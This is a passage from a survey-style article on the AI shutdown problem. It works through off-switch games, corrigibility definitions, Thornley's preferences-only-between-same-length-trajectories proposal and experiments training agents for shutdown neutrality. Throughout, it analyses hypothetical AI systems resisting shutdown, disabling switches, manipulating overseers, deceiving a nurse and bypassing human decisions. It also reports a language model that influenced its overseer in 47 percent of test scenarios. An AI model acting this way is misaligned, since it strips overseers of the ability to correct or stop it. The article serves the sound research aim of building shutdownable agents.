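|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The human's decision is worth 4 to the robot. If the switch were broken, the robot would give up any amount below 4 to repair it, whereas an agent under utility indifference would not give up even 0.1.

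This works only if the human's decision depends on the plan's value. If lightning stopped the robot half the time regardless of its plan, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to protect itself and act.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human decides wrongly with probability $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times10-0.4\,e\times10=6-10e.$$

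This falls below 2, the value of acting, once $e$ exceeds 0.4. If the plan is good with probability $p$ instead of 0.6, waiting is worth $10p-10e$ and acting $20p-10$, so the robot prefers to wait only if $e<1-p$, that is, if the human is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. A robot that is 99 percent sure of its plan defers only to a human who errs less than 1 percent of the time, and one that is completely sure bypasses anyone who might stop a good plan.

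People would sometimes want a robot not to defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off-switch. But the same reasoning leads an overconfident robot to bypass a competent adult.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U_a)$ be the probability that the human lets a plan of value $U_a$ go ahead. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

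$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U_a)]-|\mu|\Pr(\text{the human overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

The first term is large when the robot is unsure of the plan's value and the human's approval rises steeply with that value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the normal distribution and allows any pattern of human error. It treats a fallible human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each case. In the hospital example, if the human stops a share $s$ of good plans and approves a share $b$ of bad ones, waiting is worth $6(1-s)-4b$.

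| The human | Value of waiting | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every bad plan and half of the good ones | 3 | Waits |
| Stops every bad plan and 70 percent of the good ones | 1.8 | Acts |
| Stops every plan | 0 | Acts |
| Approves every plan | 2 | Waits or acts |

An overseer who never lets a bad plan through can therefore still lose control of this robot by being too cautious.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less sure of its plans than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the added uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces, because it chooses badly among its options. The loss grows with the number of actions available.

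### When the robot has the wrong goal

The robot in the game is uncertain about the human's goal but guaranteed to pursue it. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens when a programming error removes that guarantee. In the paper's example, a risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe plan is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, which makes the risky plan look worth 2 or 54. This robot is still uncertain, but it prefers the risky plan under both possibilities, so nothing the human says can change its choice.

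The faulty robot loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown command that the robot may choose to obey makes no difference. If the designers instead hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe plan and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. This gives an average of 0.9, unless the robot can find a route that avoids the place where the command works.

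Carey argues that giving the robot doubts about its own programming too is impractical, because it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and reasoning over all possible worlds and goals is intractable. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a simpler check, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps deferring if it can't predict the human's orders. Carey's counterexample is a robot that mistakes two different actions for the same one. It appears to predict the orders perfectly, then carries out the wrong action when the trial ends. If the right action was to shut down, the robot will ignore that order permanently. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the program is wrong.

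A robot could also have reason to defer even if it has no doubt about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it might know exactly what the human wants but not know a fact that makes its plan disastrous. Clark therefore limits his argument for resistance to agents that have no doubt about either their goal or their competence in pursuing it. He accepts that an agent with well-calibrated doubts and a reliable overseer has an incentive to defer.

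### When the robot and the human see different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, even a perfectly rational human and a robot with the same goal may do best if the robot sometimes acts without giving her the chance to switch it off.

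In their example, an AI assistant has code that deletes some files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell which type of code she is approving. Her best response is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it is +2. The pair then averages $(-1+5)/4=1$. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. When asked, the human still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the pair's average rises to $(3-1+0+5)/4=7/4$.

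Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the human observes everything relevant that the assistant observes. Giving the human more information, but still not everything relevant that the assistant observes, can make the assistant defer less. In another example with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

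Communication helps if the assistant can communicate enough. If the assistant above could report the type of code, it could always wait, and the pair would earn 2. But Garber and colleagues construct cases where the assistant can send only a limited set of messages, and adding one more changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. They also consider a human who draws no conclusions from being asked. Giving this human more information can lower the payoff, so an assistant that chose what she saw could have a reason to show her less.

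In these examples the assistant bypasses the human for her own benefit. Operators therefore can't tell from a bypass alone whether something is wrong, since an assistant with a faulty goal could skip the same questions.

### When the answer is not worth waiting for

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons why uncertain agents might not defer. They might not value learning, and even if they do, they might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

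Neither problem arises in the simplest version of the game, where waiting does at least as well as the alternatives in every case. Once the human can err, waiting can turn out worse than the alternatives, so the robot's choice depends on how it evaluates gambles. With an error rate of 10 percent, a robot that maximises expected utility waits, because waiting has an expected utility of 5 and acting has 2. A robot that cares only about its chance of getting the full 10 will act, because acting gives it a 60 percent chance and waiting gives it 54 percent. A robot that judges each option by its worst outcome makes the safe but useless choice of switching itself off.

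Uncertainty about what the human's answer reveals has a similar effect to human error. Suppose the answer reflects her real preferences with probability $q$ and is otherwise no better than a coin toss. Waiting is then worth $6q+(1-q)\times1=1+5q$, so the robot defers only if $q$ is above 0.2. This threshold is low, but it rises as the robot becomes surer of its plan.

The robot may also have a better source of information than the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their model includes no other source, and that a robot with alternatives might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. If the human errs 10 percent of the time and the robot would err only 5 percent of the time when judging its plan from the hospital's records, using the records is worth 5.5 and waiting for the human is worth 5. So a robot that gets better at learning what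 people want may have less reason to keep its switch working.

Asking also uses human attention, so the robot in the hospital example stops asking if the penalty for each question exceeds 4. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes separate penalties for asking and for overseeing. The AI incurs the penalty for asking even when the human trusts it, so the corrections have to be valuable enough to make up for the questions that change nothing. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game as a special case of a longer interaction in which the AI repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask. In that interaction, the AI's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned and doesn't require uncertainty about the human's goal.

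### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what operators need from an agent without assuming that it is uncertain or that it maximises anything. In their model, the agent first makes a decision that may influence the human. The human then requests shutdown ($H=0$) or doesn't, and the agent decides how to respond. The outcome $S=0$ means that the agent and any agents it has created, such as the hospital robot's carts, have shut down.

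An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** A request always leads to shutdown, or $P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1$. The "do" means that this must hold even if someone makes a request in a situation where the human normally wouldn't.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect letting it continue to be worse than stopping it. She may also request shutdown when it isn't necessary.
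- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down does no harm on average, or $E[U_{S=0}]\ge0$, where $U$ is the human's utility and 0 is a neutral level.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent's expected benefit to the human is never negative. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient agent stops. The result is therefore at least as good on average as always shutting down, which is at least neutral because the agent is cautious.

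Without caution, the hospital robot could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. If it took over the ventilators, a vigilant nurse would have no reason to switch it off, since doing so would kill patients. Obedience also prevents the robot from overriding an overcautious overseer. The robot in the off-switch game bypasses a human who stops 70 percent of good plans, but an obedient robot stops whenever she asks.

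Carey and Everitt contrast this with "shutdown alignment", which requires the agent to stop whenever it should, with or without a request. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the opposite of the instruction she would otherwise give, then does the opposite of what she says. It stops at the right times, but if she came to care about being obeyed, it would leave her worse off than shutting down would. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is sure to do at least as well as shutdown after any change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilance intact.

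The definition permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human who expects a net benefit has no need to stop it. The definition also requires constant supervision.

Building such an agent is harder than defining it. Carey and Everitt discuss causal indifference, a variant of utility indifference in which the agent prepares for the off-switch being pressed and for it not being pressed, but ignores its own influence on which happens. This gives it a reason to build machines that can stop, but no reason to keep its operators properly informed. An agent that learns human values, like the robot in the off-switch game, is shutdown aligned if it knows those values and everything the human observed, can control its own shutdown, and never receives an unnecessary shutdown request.

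Carey and Everitt also propose maximising any reward subject to the three conditions of vigilance, caution and obedience. But checking vigilance and caution directly requires the human's true utility function, and designers who had that could tell the agent to maximise it. In practice, designers would have to use approximations, such as interpretability tools to detect lies and penalties for irreversible actions. Obedience doesn't depend on human values, but it does require a definition of shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that, apart from Martin and colleagues, few researchers have studied how to define it, and suggest that an agent should ideally end its influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user.

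### A reward for waiting

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* rewards deference directly. Its agent plays a version of the partially observable game and has five separate reward functions, with the largest weight on the first and the smallest on the last:

| Value | Reward |
|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching off without asking |
| Access to the switch | Minus any expected change in whether the switch works |
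| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in how well the situation serves a set of other goals |
| The task | The ordinary reward, between $-B$ and $B$ |

Suppose the task reward lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, while deference has a weight of 43, access 23, truthfulness 22 and low impact 21. An agent that acts instead of waiting loses 2 × 43 = 86. It could gain at most 44 from truthfulness, 21 from low impact and 20 from the task, a total of 85, so it waits. Access to the switch doesn't affect this comparison. By Theorem 1, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, an agent following the best policy always waits, speaks truthfully, minimises its impact and only then pursues the task.

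This holds regardless of what each side can observe or how unreliable the human is. The self-driving car would therefore wait for the toddler's permission. Nayebi acknowledges that corrigibility and benefit are independent, and also assumes vigilance and caution to guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average. Truthfulness alone doesn't ensure vigilance, because an agent that says nothing gets the full reward for truthfulness.

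To measure access to the switch, Nayebi needs a formal test of whether it works. Let $f(S,\text{action},\text{reply})$ be the state that follows state $S$. The off-states, which are meant to be absorbing, are all the states that follow either the agent switching itself off or the agent waiting and the human replying OFF:

$$\mathcal S_{\text{off}}=\{f(S,\text{OFF},\varnothing),\ f(S,\text{wait},\text{OFF}) : S\in\mathcal S\}.$$

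The switch works in $S$ if $f(S,\text{wait},\text{OFF})$ is an off-state. But every state of that form is an off-state by definition, so the switch passes this test even if someone has cut its wires and the robot drives on after the human says OFF. The agent can therefore never lose a reward given for access to the switch. To repair the test, designers would need to define the off-states independently of the button, for example as states in which the motors and processors have stopped for good.

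Theorem 2 allows for errors in learning the rewards and in planning. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most a constant times the total error. With the weights above, the constant is about 2.3, so the theorem guarantees a probability under 1 percent only if the total error is below about 0.004. Nayebi regards learning the rewards accurately as an ordinary machine-learning problem. However, the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible histories, whereas ordinary training reduces the average error on the histories in its data.

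Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create copies with the same values, but only under very restrictive conditions. The smallest safety margin must exceed a bound on total future reward, because otherwise future rewards could outweigh the penalty for a violation now. Since that margin is less than the weight on low impact and the bound contains the sum of all the weights, the discount factor must be below 1/9. The theorem's guarantee of net benefit also requires the task reward to be exactly at its maximum in every safe history. These conditions make the theorem of little use for a robot that plans a day's deliveries.

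Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these requirements. For any program, one can construct an agent that violates them if and only if the program halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Nayebi argues that a randomised check over a fixed number of steps can be efficient. A tampered agent could pass such a check and still disable its switch one step after the check ends.

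## Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference about when its operators shut it down, so it needs neither compensation nor uncertainty about its goal.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that show why agents with ordinary preferences have trouble pursuing their goals competently while also obeying a shutdown button and not interfering with it.

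### Why a preference leads to interference

In his model, an agent is about to find out whether someone will press its button. If someone does, it shuts down immediately, and otherwise it carries on. It has three actions, which change only the probability of a press: Prevent ($f$), Leave ($g$) and Cause ($h$), with $f<g<h$. By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers carrying on will always choose Prevent, and one that prefers shutdown will always choose Cause. The theorem assumes six conditions:

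1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
2. It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present actions.
3. It doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, only about what follows.
4. Shifting probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are transitive. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
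6. It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Suppose $f$, $g$ and $h$ are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the hospital robot. Condition 2 lets us treat each action as a gamble between being on and being off. Carrying on after Prevent and carrying on after Leave are different outcomes, because a trajectory includes the agent's past actions, but condition 3 makes them equally good. The robot therefore chooses between a 90, a 50 and a 10 percent chance of staying on. By condition 6, it takes the 90 percent chance if it even slightly prefers staying on.

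In this model, an agent gives up nothing by interfering. The Third Theorem considers agents that must give something up to interfere, and shows that patient ones may still do it. Suppose the robot would rather make 4 deliveries today and 9 tomorrow than 5 on each day, and would rather make 5 on each day than make 5 today and then shut down. By transitivity, it also prefers making 4 today and 9 tomorrow to making 5 today and then shutting down, so it would give up a delivery today to avoid being off tomorrow, and a more patient robot would give up more.

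These results would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that such agents are rare. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. The agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one.

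This theorem assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that given any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equally good. Thornley looks for a condition that designers could drop, and chooses completeness. Dropping the condition that the agent can think one step ahead would make it useless. Armstrong's compensation drops condition 1, but has the side effects described earlier. Training an agent to dislike interfering with its button would drop condition 3, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident the dislike was strong and general enough.

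### Preferences only between runs of equal length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown, and designers can define shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Preferences are defined by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it would always choose A, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

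An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option shows which. In his example, a customer picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, but would always take mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. If she is indifferent between the two original flavors, adding chips to the mint will make her choose it over pistachio every time. If she has a preferential gap, she will still pick at random.

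Suppose the hospital robot must choose between 5 deliveries with shutdown at noon and 5 deliveries with shutdown at six. An indifferent robot would take the noon shutdown if it came with a sixth delivery. A POST robot would still choose at random, even if the noon shutdown came with 500 deliveries. If both options ended at noon, it would always take the one with more deliveries. Putting raisins in the mint would give the customer a preference, but no improvement to one option would give the robot a preference between different shutdown times.

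In principle, someone could exploit these gaps. The robot might swap 6 deliveries by noon for 5 deliveries by six, and then swap those for 5 deliveries by noon, which is worse than what it started with. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational because the agent's choices then depend on its past, but his proposal only requires that designers can train an agent to behave this way.

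### From random choice to allowing shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent which picks at random between run lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between lengths that are guaranteed. Every action leaves some chance of every length. Resisting shutdown might give the agent a 99 percent chance of a longer run, and allowing shutdown might give it a 1 percent chance, but both longer and shorter runs remain possible either way. A competent agent would not assign any length zero probability, because no later evidence could then raise that probability, and the agent would accept absurd bets against that length.

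The agent can have preferences between two gambles with the same set of possible lengths. Four further conditions determine what it does:

- **It has preferences only between such gambles.** Designers can train this directly, or it follows from POST and three conditions that Thornley expects any competent agent to meet.
- **It doesn't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them.** A customer who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the shop to favour one.
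- **It never picks an option if it prefers another available one.** It chooses at random among whatever remains.
- **Resisting shutdown has a cost.** For every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every possible length and better at one of them.

The first two conditions imply neutrality, which means that the agent never pays to shift probability between lengths. With the other two, it follows that the agent never resists. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips and can give one up to make an early shutdown less likely:

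| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 (probability 0.9) | 0 (probability 0.1) |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent, which has no preference about how long it runs, compares resisting shutdown with allowing it separately for each of the two possible run lengths. It finds that allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so it allows it.

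Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better for short runs and the other for long ones. Suppose one action earns the user $1 now, and another earns nothing now but $3 at the next step if the agent is still on. To settle such cases, Thornley derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+. The agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

$$\sum_{l}u_l(X)>\sum_{l}u_l(Y),$$

where $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $l$. The probability of each length doesn't appear. Taking the dollar scores $1+1=2$ and investing scores $0+3=3$, so the agent invests. The derivation requires the agent to maximise expected utility among runs of any one length, and the designers to train in a common scale for the different lengths.

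An agent like this behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. Unlike a compensated agent, it need not make long-term investments just before a likely shutdown, because its designers can scale down the utilities of long runs. But a neutral agent also won't give up utility to be shut down earlier. If the hospital robot's button is broken and repairing it would reduce the robot's utility by 0.1 for every run length, the robot leaves it broken. Thornley aims only for an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, and leaves out the other parts of corrigibility.

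### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and several co-authors devised a reward scheme called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). According to Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), this earlier work used only a simple learning algorithm and trained agents on a single gridworld. Their paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extends the work to neural networks and tests these on gridworlds not seen in training.

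In each gridworld, the agent collects coins before a fixed shutdown time and can delay the shutdown by stepping on a button. It plays the same gridworld 32 times in a row without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ gives the reward

$$r(c)=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, and $k$ is the number of available lengths. $m$ is the largest total value the agent could collect at that length, so collecting all of it earns the same reward before discounting whether the run is short or long. The term $(i-1)/k$ is the number of times the agent would have chosen each length if it had divided its choices evenly. The reward is lower for lengths it has chosen more often than that and higher for lengths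 it has chosen less often.

With two lengths and $\lambda=0.9$, an agent that always takes the long run and collects everything earns about 15.9 over the 32 rounds. One that tosses a fair coin each time earns about 32.7 on average. Alternating would also work, but the agent can't do this without remembering its last choice. The earlier work proved that every policy that maximises this reward over more than one round scores as high as possible on two measures:

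$$\text{Neutrality}(\pi)=-\sum_{l}\Pr{}_\pi(l)\log_2\Pr{}_\pi(l),$$

$$\text{Usefulness}(\pi)=\sum_{l}\Pr{}_\pi(l)\,\frac{E_\pi(C\mid l)}{\max_{\pi'}E_{\pi'}(C\mid l)}.$$

$\Pr_\pi(l)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to length $l$, and $C$ is the total value of the coins collected. Neutrality measures how random the choice of length is, in bits. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available for the length it chose.

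Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps each. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice questions that described gridworlds in words. They compared these agents with default agents, whose reward was each coin's plain value. The table gives average scores on the test sets over five training runs.

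| Agent | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.747 |
| A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.966 |

In a gridworld with two lengths, a neutrality of 0.75 means the agent chooses one of them about 79 percent of the time. The DReST language model delayed shutdown in 436 of 1,000 test questions and always took the best coin for its chosen length. The PPO and A2C agents collected a larger share of coins than the default agents in new gridworlds, although they had done worse in the training ones. The researchers suspect that choosing at random made the agents less likely to memorise the training gridworlds.

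Another test was closer to real resistance. In each of 100 scenarios, the language model could influence a human overseer, which promised a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, or leave oversight intact and earn more reward at each given length. The default model influenced the overseer 91 percent of the time and the DReST model 47 percent. This is a large drop, but a neutral agent should never have chosen to influence the overseer. A rate of 47 percent is about what we would expect if the model had learned to pick at random whenever a choice affected how long it ran. Thornley says competent agents will avoid this failure. Cullen and colleagues leave for future work whether training for POST leads to Neutrality+ when outcomes are uncertain.

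They also acknowledge that POST may be as hard to instil reliably as good values. Thornley expects it to be easier because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts. Deciding whether an action counts as resistance requires more judgement, since trainers must distinguish avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user, which is resistance, from avoiding it by satisfying the user, which is not.

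### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad objects that neutral agents forgo large gains from running longer. In his example, an agent runs for 2 steps, or for 5 if it presses a delay button. Suppose it can collect coins worth 2 if it runs for 2 steps and 6 if it runs for 5.

| Policy | Neutrality | Usefulness | Average value of coins | Average if the long run offers 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
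| Always 5 steps | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Even odds | 1 | 1 | 4 | 501 |

At even odds, each of the two lengths contributes $-\frac12\log_2\frac12=\frac12$, so neutrality is one bit. All three policies score the maximum on the formal measure of usefulness, because it compares the agent only with what it could have collected at the same length. Thorstad points out that the loss in coins has no upper limit. An agent with even odds between two lengths never loses more than half of the best result, but with ten lengths the loss could approach nine tenths.

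He compares the agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he will be better off keeping the money whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. The tax dodger's reasoning fails because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money in jail, and a neutral agent has no corresponding preference between short and long runs. This answers the charge that the agent reasons badly by its own standards, but it doesn't help operators who prefer the long run.

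Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful. Outside training, they won't choose at random how long to run. They can invest for later steps, and they can take care of themselves, because shutdown means receiving the shutdown signal and being disabled doesn't count. In his example, a robot can cross a busy road immediately or wait for a gap in the traffic. Crossing immediately carries a 50 percent chance of being disabled for the rest of its run, so its expected utility is 2, compared with 3 for waiting. Shutdown comes at step 5 in either case, so the options don't differ in length and the robot waits.

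Operators still lose some deliveries, because a neutral robot won't give up one delivery to ask them to postpone a shutdown, even if it could then make 1,000 more. Many operators would accept this loss, since they can choose not to press the shutdown button.

A neutral agent can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still on at the next step, it earns another $100. It has a 99 percent chance of still being on if it works and a 1 percent chance if it steals, so the user can expect about $100 from work and $3 from theft. The agent steals anyway, because stealing earns a dollar more than working for either run length. Thornley replies that such an agent at least lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to dislike stealing.

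### What a request tells the agent

Thorstad also questions whether the First Theorem shows that dangerous agents would resist being switched off. In Thornley's model, the agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad adds an earlier step where a human may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request changes two things.

The request to stop gives the robot information, as it does in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot values carrying on at 10, but thinks there is a 0.1 percent chance of a disaster worth −1,000, so carrying on is worth about 9 on average. If its operators are 100 times as likely to ask it to stop when a disaster is coming, a request raises the chance of disaster to about 9 percent. Carrying on is then worth about −82, and the robot would rather be off. The theorem still holds, but it now implies that the robot will try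 to get the button pressed. This would violate Thornley's requirements, though not Thorstad's looser ones.

An agent may also care about respecting requests. It could be indifferent to whether it has touched the button if nobody has asked it to stop, but strongly prefer complying to refusing once someone has. Condition 3 of the First Theorem then fails, so the theorem does not apply.

Thornley's doubts about training agents to dislike interfering with shutdown also apply to this kind of respect. Thorstad replies that designers need to train this dislike only if agents are otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which the theorem doesn't establish. The two disagree mainly about how likely ordinary training is to fail. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, for cases where an agent has neither good values nor a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

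### When resisting is cheap

Thornley's result depends on resistance having some drawback for the agent. Without one, neutrality doesn't rule out resistance, and the agent might choose it at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which also uses incomplete preferences, sets a stricter standard. Once someone has instructed the agent to shut down, blocking the shutdown must always be worse than some other option.

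Thornley argues that resisting shutdown almost always takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals. He describes an exception in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient place. He calls this accidental resistance and recommends having several ways to switch the agent off.

Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt suggested a harder case, in which surviving an attempt to resist is evidence that the agent is powerful. In the paperclip example, the agent might expect 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and is still running at the second step. Resisting then gives a worse result than allowing shutdown if the run is short, but a better one if it is long. With equal scales for the two lengths, resisting scores $0+10=10$ under Neutrality+ and allowing shutdown scores $1+3=4$,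 so the agent resists.

Thornley answers that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put as little effort as possible into resisting and would probably fail. In his example, a minimal effort raises the chance of reaching the second step from 10 percent to 10.01 percent. This assumes that weak efforts have weak effects. A robot that could disable its button by unplugging one cable, or put off a nurse with one false answer, might succeed with almost no effort. Thornley adds that hiding resistance takes extra effort, so neutral agents would tend to resist openly, and that operators can give agents more reasons not to resist. Even a patchy aversion to resisting would help, as would a promise to stop trading with any agent caught resisting.

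Neutral agents also share a weakness with compensated ones. A compensated agent may arrange for someone to press the button after bad news, and a neutral agent may prevent shutdown after good news. Suppose an agent will earn either $3 or nothing at its last step, depending on a coin toss, and will probably be shut down early if the toss goes well. Before the toss, it could build a robot that prevents early shutdown if the toss goes well. A larger share of the runs that reach the last step would then earn the $3, raising their average total from $2.50 to $3.33. The average for runs that end early stays at $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot if doing so is free.

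Thornley replies that an agent can do this only if it can commit itself in advance, because once the coin has landed, the agent would no longer give anything up to resist. Building the robot would also use resources, and Neutrality+ rules it out if it would use enough of them. He argues similarly about successors that copying itself is the easiest way for a neutral agent to get help, and the copies are neutral too. To create a helper that resists shutdown, the agent would probably have to run its own training process, which people would have a better chance of noticing.
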